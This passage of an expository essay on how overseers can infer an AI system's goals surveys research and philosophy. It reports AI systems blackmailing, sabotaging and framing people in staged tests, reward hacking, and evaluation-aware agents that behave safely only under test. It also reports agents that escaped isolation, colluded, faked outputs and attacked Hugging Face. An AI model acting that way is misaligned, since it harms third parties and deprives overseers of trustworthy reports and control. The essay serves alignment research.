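An experiment with a hidden persona produced the largest effect. The data included 90 answers, in an unusual format, that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added to the training prompts. When tested without the instruction, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. With the instruction restored,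 the rate was close to 100%, excluding one model in which the inoculation had failed. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back, although the rate varied greatly between models.

The simple version of explaining away doesn't predict this. If the instruction had only reduced how much was left to learn, the persona should not have become stronger under the instruction than it was after ordinary training. The models also seem to have learned to associate the persona with a certain kind of prompt.

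One way to weaken such a link is to train the model on answers that it already gives under the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with false answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's false answers. The model trained on its own answers also showed no detectable misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning. This fits the formula, since the model has less to learn from answers it would have given anyway. But the same approach did not help Qwen3-32B.

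To avoid everyday words, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, gave a 120-billion-parameter model a new vocabulary item with no prior meaning. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about AIs that behave unsafely in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new item, and safely everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that put the model in quarantine mode.

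When the new item was absent from the prompt, the model gave risky advice in 21% of tests and misbehaved in 17% of tests on other subjects, compared with 49% and 41% for a model without the documents. Putting the label in the prompts without first teaching its meaning did not help, which agrees with the placebo tests. But documents that only described an AI steering every conversation to baking also reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the benefit may come from marking a context as special, whatever its meaning. The results were inconsistent for a smaller and a larger model in the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed the risky advice better.

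Ordinary words could still reopen the quarantine:

| System prompt, without the new item | Risky advice | Misalignment on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on harmful advice, all four prompts had produced 0% and 2%.

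In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) investigated what the effective prompts have in common. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on harmful advice with the "malicious" inoculation. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. For a range of other prompts, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations just before it answered and compared them with the average during inoculated training.

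Prompts that put the model in a similar internal state tended to bring back more of the behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for textual similarity. In a second test, which inoculated against capital letters, internal similarity again correlated strongly with the behaviour (0.90 and 0.92), while textual similarity had a slightly negative correlation. These correlations don't establish that the internal state causes the behaviour, but they suggest that the relevant similarity is between the model's internal states, which someone reading the prompts may not see.

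Every inoculated example includes the instruction, so "misbehave when the prompt asks for it" and "misbehave when the context resembles this training" select the same responses in all of those examples. The two rules differ when a prompt forbids unexpected characters, and there the models' behaviour often fits the second rule better. The models therefore learned a different condition from the one the developers' instruction expressed.

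How far that condition extends depends on the model and the data. With another inoculation prompt, about giving answers that a famous twentieth-century person might have given, the Hitler persona returned only under very similar wording. Topic can also matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless and without fish. The model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip but to none about being bored on a road trip, so a test that never mentioned fish or the sea would have missed the problem.

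### Responses that give their reasons

The reason can also go into the response. Anthropic did this to deal with a fault in its model Claude Sonnet 4. In staged situations where the model could protect itself or advance its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime, it did so in 22% of tests on average.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated similar situations and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant had resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to oppose deception and respect human decisions, and again kept only those in which the assistant did not misbehave. They deleted the extra instructions before training. The new responses contained more explicit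 reasoning about ethics and values, and training on the best set cut the rate to about 3%.

The most efficient dataset, "difficult advice", looked quite different. In it, the user faces a dilemma and could get what they want by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant only advises them. The dataset has just 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training data | Tokens | Rate of taking the bait |
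|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Responses that avoid the bait | About 30 million | 15% |
| Responses that avoid it and reason about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More responses of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, without rewriting the responses | Not given | 19% |

The last row comes from an ablation, a test that removes one step of a process to measure its effect. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a user's question and improved it. It then wrote an answer under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, and rewrote that answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Skipping the improvement to the question raised the rate to 2%, which was within the margin of error, while skipping the final rewrite raised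 it to 19%.

Training on the advice data also gave better results on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, so the benefit extended beyond the three staged situations. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from those it was trained on.

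Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating it. The comparison between 15% and 3% supports a weaker claim, because adding reasons to a response changes the output, and responses that "did not take the bait" can still differ in conduct. In one response written with the extra instructions, the assistant plans to record a flawed decision, object to it openly and look for proper channels, whereas in one written without them, it mostly analyses its situation and goals. Training on the first kind gives a model more examples of what to do as well as more reasons for doing it.

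Response quality also varied. Rewriting an answer with the constitution in view could add reasons, but it could also make the answer clearer, change its recommendation or remove poor advice. The ablation shows that the rewriting was crucial, but not which part of it mattered. Dataset size is a less likely explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset.

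A result in their appendix connects these experiments to inoculation. Prompts that tell the model to be ruthless make bad behaviour more likely, but putting such a prompt before very well-behaved training responses reduced misalignment further. In Bhalla and colleagues' terms, the prompt makes the good response harder to explain, so training has to push harder towards it. The response is the same with or without the prompt, so better reasoning can't have caused the further reduction.

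### Separating the reason from the extra text

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether extra words help regardless of what they say. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to put its answers to maths questions in a box, and measured how often it then boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas.

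| What the training responses contained | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| The boxed answer alone | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box, then the boxed answer | 94.5% |
| An irrelevant sentence about a larger set of problems, then the boxed answer | 62.5% |

The irrelevant sentence produced well over half of the improvement, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. Comparing examples with and without reasons can therefore greatly overstate what the reasons contribute. Measured against the most effective filler, the content of the stated policy accounts for 32 percentage points.

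That policy is barely a reason, since it tells the model what to do in general but not why. Part of its effect comes from being written down. When de la Fuente and Conmy started the model's answer with the sentence, the model became more likely to use a box. Writing out reasons may also have affected Claude, which after the advice training wrote ethical objections to blackmail before choosing what to do. One could test this by preventing Claude from writing the objections and checking whether it still declined to blackmail anyone.

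A second comparison replaces one reason with another. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on everyday advice about topics such as food and pest control. In one set of responses, the reasons given for the advice were about animal suffering. Another, the "stripped" set, kept the practical recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons for them. On 200 new prompts, the models trained on the animal-centred reasons showed more concern for animals than those trained on the stripped set.

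This is closer to keeping the action and changing the reason than anything in the Anthropic study, because both sets recommend the same things and give reasons. Its weak point is that another model scored each answer for concern about animal welfare, and a model that has learned to mention suffering will score well even if its recommendations haven't changed. Counting how often the two models recommended different things would better show whether the rationale affects choices. In a parallel test about resisting shutdown, the rationale was only partly different, because the stripped responses still argued for keeping the system running and listed the downsides of shutting it down.

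### Reasons taught in advance

Experimenters can change the reason without changing the fine-tuning data by putting the reason in documents that the model trains on first. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the values they were supposed to have, then on examples of behaviour. In the paper's introductory example, one model's documents attributed its cheese preferences to valuing affordable products, and the other's attributed them to pro-American values. Both models then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first favoured affordability on other subjects and the second favoured America.

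Of these designs, this one best matches the idea of two rationales for the same behaviour. Neither the requests nor the responses in fine-tuning can explain the difference, but the extra information in the documents can. A model might become pro-American from reading about pro-American values, even without the fine-tuning conversations about cheese. Showing that the rationale shaped what the model learned from those conversations would require the two stages together to have a larger effect than the documents alone.

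Documents may also make a trained behaviour last longer. De la Fuente and Conmy took two models that Li and colleagues had trained to be less self-interested, one with preparatory documents and one without, and trained both further on harmless, unrelated answers. At the worst point, the model without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement and the model with them had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

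But reinforcement learning can override a rationale taught in this way. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) compares models trained on documents that set out a charter of values with models that had not seen the charter. The documents made a large difference to how the models behaved when further training consisted of imitating examples. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both kinds of model had learned to prefer the profitable option. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning, but their training was aimed at making the model harmless, which the documents also encouraged.

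The models in the charter experiment could still recall the charter. When they reasoned in writing, they often used it to narrow down their options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the profitable option anyway.

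## What overseers can learn from tests, stated goals and internal states

A model can quote a charter of values and still act against it, so overseers deciding whether to trust it will want more evidence than its stated goals. They can also observe what it does in situations where different objectives would lead to different actions, and examine the activity inside its network.

### Choices that separate objectives

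In the example with three features (coin, end and signal), training settled only that an outcome with all three is a success and an outcome with none is a failure. That left the other six kinds of outcome open, so 64 objectives were still possible.

A tester can settle each of the six with one choice. To find out whether the agent counts the coin alone as a success, she offers it two doors. The first leads to the coin without the end or the signal. The second gives a 50% chance of all three features and a 50% chance of none. An agent that counts the coin alone as a success prefers the first door, where success is certain, and an agent that counts it as a failure prefers the second. She would learn less from offering a choice between the coin and nothing, because an agent that counted both as failures might take the coin anyway.

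Each answer halves the number of objectives that fit, so six two-way choices reduce 64 objectives to one. Five could not be enough, because they have only 32 possible sets of answers.

Tests can also show whether the agent is after the coin or the signal, which training on the signal could not do. A tester doesn't have to give any feedback, so she can avoid teaching the agent to pursue the signal.

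The choices identify the objective's extension over eight kinds of outcome. An agent that wants the coin for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to something else can still choose the same door every time. To tell them apart, the tester needs a situation where the coin is no longer useful, like the mazes with too many keys.

The agent also has to be informed and competent. If somebody swaps the doors without telling it, an agent that wants the coin walks into the lottery, and a tester who doesn't know about the swap concludes that the coin alone counts as a failure. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a related result about inferring a person's goal from an interaction. In its example, a person has one of two goals and achieves it 90% of the time. If the interface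 swaps the results, the success rate falls to zero, but the record of the interaction contains exactly as much information about the goal as before. An observer has to know about the swap to interpret the record correctly.

How far can experiments of this kind go when an objective gives every state a number, and not just a pass or a fail? Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagined an experimenter who can decide where every action leads from every state. The agent always acts optimally, and the experimenter sees its whole policy. Their method has two stages:

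1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Its choice shows which it values at least as highly. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar procedure finds the worst.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds shows how good a gamble has to be before the agent accepts it, which gives the state's value on a scale from worst to best.

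With 64 states, finding the best state takes six experiments, finding the worst takes six more, and placing all the others to within a hundredth of the scale takes another seven, for a total of 19. In general, the number of experiments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed.

This recovers the reward function except for its scale and an added constant, neither of which affects any choice. Potential-based shaping adds no further ambiguity, because Amin and Singh's rewards depend only on the state the agent arrives in, whereas shaping also depends on the state it leaves. Experiments also cannot rule out that the agent values all states equally, because indifference fits any behaviour.

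Real experimenters have less control. In a second setting, Amin and Singh could only add walls to a grid of 100 squares. The agent valued one square at 10 points, five at 1 point and the rest at 0. Amin and Singh tried 1,300 ways of inferring these values from a single maze, and even the best left an error of more than 5 points. Using several mazes can help. If an agent always passes through square y on its way to square x, an observer can't tell whether it values y. Seeing the agent go to y when y is close and x is far away would show that it does value y.

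Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, doubt that agents built on language models meet the conditions for this result, which include acting optimally and generalising a goal perfectly to new environments. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square on grids presented as text. On 7 by 7 grids 97.3% of its moves were optimal, but on 15 by 15 grids only 78.7% were. A wrong move on a large grid might mean that the model has a different goal, or only that it failed to work out the best route.

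The researchers also added a key to some grids that had no door. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect it learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. In another design, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Both routes were optimal, so a test that only checked whether the model took a shortest path could not have detected a preference for keys.

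### Tests that the system recognises

Suppose outcomes have a fourth feature, whether the agent is being tested. There are now 16 kinds of outcome and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible objectives. Eight of the 16 kinds occur only outside tests. If the agent always recognises a test, and treats training as one, then a tester can settle only the other eight. That leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible objectives, including "get the coin" and "get the coin when tested and reach the end otherwise".

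Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' work gives a way to measure how much observation leaves unknown about an agent's goal. They put two goals in the same *behaviour class* if they lead to the same policy in every history that could occur. Watching the agent can at best identify the class, not which goal in it the agent has. If a hundred goals lead to two behaviours, observation reveals at most one bit, the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of a hundred equally likely goals would take about 6.6 bits. If 99 of those goals share one behaviour, observation reveals 0.08 bits on average.

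In the example with four features, recognisable tests sort the 65,536 objectives into 256 classes of 256 objectives each. These tests can supply at most 8 of the 16 bits needed to identify an objective, no matter how many times the tester repeats them.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a goal might stay hidden. One is that two goals may lead to the same behaviour. Telling them apart requires new situations, since goals that lead to the same behaviour over one range of possible histories can lead to different behaviour over a wider range. The other is that two different behaviours may leave the same record, which better records solve.

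Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls an agent *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on a signal that is correlated with being evaluated. The paper's main theorem assumes that:

- the evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions;
- policies can depend on such a signal;
- two objectives lead to the same behaviour throughout that set but to different behaviour elsewhere.

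Every possible test result is then equally probable under both objectives, so the evaluator cannot tell which one the agent has.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption and would follow from the first and third alone. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and does not claim that alignment can never be verified. Evaluation awareness explains why adding more tests may not help. If the agent recognises the new tests too, they cannot distinguish an objective that changes outside tests from one that doesn't.

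A toy example in the paper shows how little an agent needs to recognise a test. The agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in actual use do. One agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. A second relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third has the goal of saving steps and takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. All three behave safely in the tests. A layout without guardrails in which the safe route is also the shortest could separate the second from the third, since only the second would have trouble with it.

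Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any action or group of actions. I measures how much the agent's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, assuming tests and use are equally likely beforehand. The formula requires I in natural units, where one bit is about 0.69. In the lava example, looking for guardrails gives I ≈ 0.22, so V can be at most 0.66. An agent that takes the shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing does so in none of the tests and half of the layouts in use, so its actual V is 0.5.

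The formula guarantees a difference of at most one percentage point only if I is at most 0.00005. This would be hard to achieve, because I covers everything the agent observes, including the task itself, and users request different tasks than testers do. Even a difference of one percentage point might be too much, because an agent that sabotaged one job in a hundred could do great damage.

Santos-Grueiro showed that a real model can behave like this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B with ordinary supervised training. The model complied fully when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt signalled one implicitly. Because it was deliberately trained to do this, the result shows that such models are possible, not that they are common.

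Overseers can try to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, or they can record ordinary use and check the records. Either method could let them observe the eight missing kinds of outcome, but only if the agent doesn't recognise the disguised tests or treat being recorded as another test.

### What a system says about its goal

A system's statements about its goals can distinguish between objectives that always lead to the same choices. "I draw triangles with equal sides" and "I draw triangles with equal angles" describe the same drawings in different ways, and "I collect keys to open chests" includes a reason for collecting the keys. If such statements were reliable, they would be the most direct evidence of how the system represents its objectives and why it pursues them.

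An AI's statement of its goal is itself an output, and training can shape it separately from the behaviour it describes. Developers could reward a talking CoinRun agent for getting the coin and, separately, for answering questions well. When they ask what it is trying to do, the approved answer would be "get the coin". The agent could learn that answer from the instructions while its moves come from a tendency to go right. Because it reaches the coin in every training level, the developers would have no reason to mark the answer wrong.

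This agent might give its answer without lying, because it may have no access to whatever produces its moves. An agent that knew it was heading for the end and wanted to hide this could give the same answer. To reward only accurate reports, developers would first have to know which reports are accurate, and the theorem on honest reporting shows what can happen when they cannot check.

A better way to judge an agent's stated goal is to test what it predicts about the agent's behaviour. An agent that says it wants the coin should turn back if the coin is behind it and go past the end wall if the coin is beyond it. This behaviour would support its statement over "I want to reach the end", but only for situations like those tested, and an agent that recognises the test could act to match its statement. For necessarily equivalent objectives, the predictions have to be about mistakes, such as which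 drawings go wrong when the ruler is faulty.

Many language models write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning can be better evidence than an answer given afterwards, because the model's later steps can depend on it, as they did in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment with boxed answers. But the reasoning may still leave out whatever determined the action.

An incident in July 2026 provided an unusually large sample of such reasoning. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR,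 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' unedited reasoning.

The agents often wrote openly about cheating. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, or around 50% by some looser criteria. About 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though as far as METR could see, these were all small and obvious trials. For those steps, the agents' reasoning was a better guide to what had happened than the record of their actions.

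The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. METR is not sure why, but one possibility it raises is that the agents never learned to hide their reasoning from a scorer because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, a model trained differently might be much less open.

Nobody could read all of this material in the time available, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the analysis agents lying, but they were not confident that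 they would have noticed one.

### What internal states add

Researchers can look for evidence inside the network with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from the network's activations. Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct how GPT-OSS-20B represented the grid. Just before the model began reasoning, the better of two probes correctly identified what was in a square about 70% of the time. It usually found the goal but also labeled nearby squares as the goal. Its best guess at the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

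The reconstructed grid helps distinguish an agent with an inaccurate map from one with a different goal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes are therefore consistent with pursuing the assigned goal using an inaccurate map. Some of this agreement must be chance, since there are only four possible moves and at least one is right on any map. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, with about 87% optimal on the first and 82.5% on the second.

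The model's activations changed as it reasoned. The reconstructed map was 75% accurate before reasoning and 60% accurate afterwards, while a probe for the model's next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. An overseer who read the activations only before or only after reasoning would miss part of what the model had represented.

Finding a concept in a network doesn't show that the concept serves as a goal. If a probe finds the coin's position in a CoinRun agent, the agent might want the coin or be trying to avoid it, since it would need the position either way. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, the prompt told the model which square was the goal, but a model told to avoid that square would also have had to represent it.

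A probe can also have the same ambiguity it is supposed to resolve. If researchers train a probe for "coin" only on levels where the coin is at the end, a probe that detects the end wall will fit their labels perfectly. The probe, like the agent, needs levels where the coin is away from the wall.

Even if the probe detects the right information, the network may not use it. One way to check is to alter the activations and see whether behaviour changes accordingly. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. Altering single layers at the places where their probes had read the map had no effect. They describe these experiments as preliminary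 and leave open whether the representations they found cause the behaviour.

Researchers could learn more about a goal from a successful experiment of this kind. If moving the represented coin redirected the agent and moving the represented wall did not, that would be good evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin. Researchers still wouldn't know whether the agent wanted the coin for its own sake. To test that, they would have to change what the agent believed the coin was good for.

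Internal evidence might also help when a system recognises that it is being tested. If researchers could find and remove the internal sign of that recognition, they could observe how the system behaves without it. Santos-Grueiro argues that overseers need some evidence beyond inputs and outputs, but adds that researchers do not yet know which internal features, if any, correspond to robust alignment. Kwon and colleagues' results on inoculated models indicate that internal states can still help overseers choose where to test.

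A hidden-objective audit can test how well all these methods work. One group trains a model towards an objective, and another group, which hasn't been told the objective, tries to discover it. The first group knows what it trained the model towards, but not necessarily what the model learned. In the inoculation experiments, for example, some models learned a wider condition for misbehaving than the one the developers had written. An auditor who reported that wider condition might be marked wrong despite describing the model correctly.

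What auditors find also depends on which questions they ask, since a model may misbehave only on certain topics, as Dubiński and colleagues' recipe model did. So if auditors find one planted objective, that is weak evidence that they would find another, especially one that nobody planted.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face in the July incident to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal the answers.

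An ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the specified way. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

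Stealing answers and studying the scorer could both be means to a passing score, and either could lead an agent to search the same company's files. They predict different behaviour in some circumstances:

| Circumstance | If the agents wanted answers | If they wanted to understand the scorer | What METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can already produce the flag | They have much less reason to attack | They still have a reason to attack | They could produce flags by July 9, and the attack took off on July 11 |
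| They believe the task is impossible | There is no genuine solution to steal | Fooling the scorer is the remaining way to pass | Many were already very confident that their task was impossible |
| They search private data | They look for solutions to their own tasks | They look for earlier runs that show how scoring works | They hoped that earlier runs would reveal details of the scorer |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence for METR's account, because they concern what the agents had and believed before the attack. But wanting answers could still explain what some of them did. An agent whose task was possible could have used a stolen solution to get the flag in the approved way, which would have satisfied even the strict scorer it imagined. Greenblatt (2026) reports that, in their written reasoning, the agents most often gave learning about the scorer as their reason, but also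 mentioned finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not implemented the second check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out. An observer who assumed the agents knew this might have concluded that they didn't care about their scores, since they kept passing up an easy way to get full marks. Given their false belief, the same behaviour fits a strong interest in passing.

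Wanting to pass doesn't explain everything, though. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own scores to get information for the others. Many of them had little to lose, because they had little budget left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but this doesn't explain why they made the effort. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher also pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. An agent might therefore have joined because it wanted to beat the scorer, because it wanted to help, or because another agent had given it a job.

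One could separate these motives by telling new copies of the agents that the scorer accepts any correct flag. Agents that only wanted to pass should submit their flags and stop. Agents that wanted credentials for another purpose should continue, and agents that were following instructions should continue as long as they keep receiving them. METR could not run this experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents because it had no access to that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either.

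## Whether a system has one true description of its goal

Suppose METR had unlimited time, copies of the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and a complete record of the model's internal activity. Its investigators might still have found two descriptions of the agents' goal that fit all the evidence equally well, and it isn't obvious that one of them would have to be true.

### Plus and quus

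The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar doubt about the meanings of words in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have said 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, but he doubts that you have ever meant addition by "plus". Perhaps you meant "quus", which Kripke defines as follows:

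x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions.

In the example of the coin that was always at the end of the level, the data were too few to separate two hypotheses, but Kripke's sceptic doesn't rely on a lack of data. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, he lets you cite any fact, including everything you have done or thought, and assumes that you remember it all perfectly. Watching you do the new sum doesn't help either, because if you say 125, he replies that you meant quus and got confused. He claims that there is no fact about whether you meant plus or quus, whereas there is a fact about what the agent will do when somebody moves the coin, even if a developer who has seen only the training levels doesn't know it.

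Any fact you offer Kripke's skeptic in reply must make it true that you meant plus and not quus, and it must also show which answer you ought to give now. You might say that you learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting the combined heap. He will ask how you know that by "count" you didn't mean "quount", which matches counting only for small heaps. Giving a further rule for how to apply "count" leaves the same problem, because you have to apply that rule too.

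Kripke presented this argument as his impression of Wittgenstein's. He endorsed neither the argument nor the solution he drew from Wittgenstein, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*.

Both demands apply to a trained agent. We have to explain what makes it true that the agent is pursuing the coin and not something else that fits all the facts, and what would count as failing by the standard of the agent's own goal.

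### What the agent would do

An agent's goal might consist in its dispositions, meaning what it would do in every situation, including those it never meets. Similarly, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. On this account, the agent in Langosco and colleagues' experiment was already disposed to run past a coin in the middle of a level, and moving the coin only revealed this.

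Kripke's sceptic objects that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anybody to add in a lifetime, so your dispositions fit both addition and "skaddition", which matches addition for all the numbers you could manage and gives 5 for the rest. Imagining you with a much larger brain doesn't help, because nobody knows what you would answer then, and you might go mad.

A simple network's goal is easier to determine than a person's. If the network has no memory and chooses its moves from pictures of a fixed size, it can receive only finitely many pictures, and its weights determine what it does with each. But its behavior still fits two objectives equally well if they differ only in ways that no picture shows, such as "get the coin" and "get whatever looks like a coin on the screen".

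Mistakes cause more trouble. A speaker might answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say that she means addition and gets each answer wrong by one, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she means some other function. By the same reasoning, an agent that always jumps too late at wide gaps would have the goal of landing in the lava there. We would already have to know its goal to call the late jumps mistakes.

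In the extreme case, an agent that always reaches the coin might hate coins and always choose the worst action by its own standards. That description fits all its dispositions. Most people would reject it as needlessly complicated, but Kripke's sceptic would reply that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact but can't create the fact.

An agent's dispositions also don't determine which of two necessarily equivalent descriptions of its goal is the true one. "Reach the coin" and "reduce the distance to the coin to zero" select the same moves in every possible level. If a goal is only a pattern of selection, an agent that has one of these goals also has the other.

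### The description that predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated talk of beliefs and desires as a way of predicting behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts a version of this view. On this view, a system has a belief or goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief or goal. This method rules out the coin-hating bungler because it assumes from the start that the agent is broadly rational.

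For Langosco and colleagues' agent, "it wants to go right" predicts more than "it wants the coin". It also predicts more than "it wants to reach the end wall", because the agent walked through the permeable wall every time. Someone who only dealt with solid walls would find going right and reaching the wall equally useful as descriptions of its movement. On Dennett's approach, there may then be no truth about which of the two is correct.

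Smith and colleagues compare this with a man who gets to work and realises he has left his keycard at home. There may be no exact answer to whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere. But he certainly doesn't believe it is at the office, or he would be looking for it there. An interpretation can therefore be vague in some respects and still be clearly right in others.

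It is difficult in practice to identify a system's goals because we have to work out its beliefs at the same time. With an animal, we can often guess that it wants food and then infer what it believes from what it does. With an AI system, we may know neither its goals nor its beliefs. For example, an agent that runs past a coin may not want coins, or it may want the coin but believe this one is a decoy because the real one was at the end of every training level. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour when the agent reaches the end of a level and finds no coin, since only an agent that wanted the coin would have a reason to start looking for it.

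### The state that causes the behaviour

A description can predict a system's behavior well without explaining how the system works. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If all the cats have pointy ears and slitted pupils, and all the dogs have floppy ears and round pupils, the network's answers fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. The paper draws on the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, in which the rule a system uses depends on the internal structure that causes its answers. If the answers come from a state that responds to ears, the network is using the ear rule, even if nobody ever shows it a cat with floppy ears.

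This account can decide between descriptions that fit equally well under the other two. One agent might calculate its distance from the coin and try to make it zero, while another compares its own square on the map with the coin's square. They could make the same moves in every possible level and still have different descriptions of their target. The mechanism also matters in practice when two systems behave alike only in training. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently.

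But identifying an internal state doesn't settle what it stands for. A state that becomes active when there is a coin on the screen will also become active for a yellow disc that looks the same. Calling it the "coin" state raises the question about plus and quus again, this time about a part of the network. Causal facts can rule out many descriptions of the state, but they don't determine which of the remaining ones is correct.

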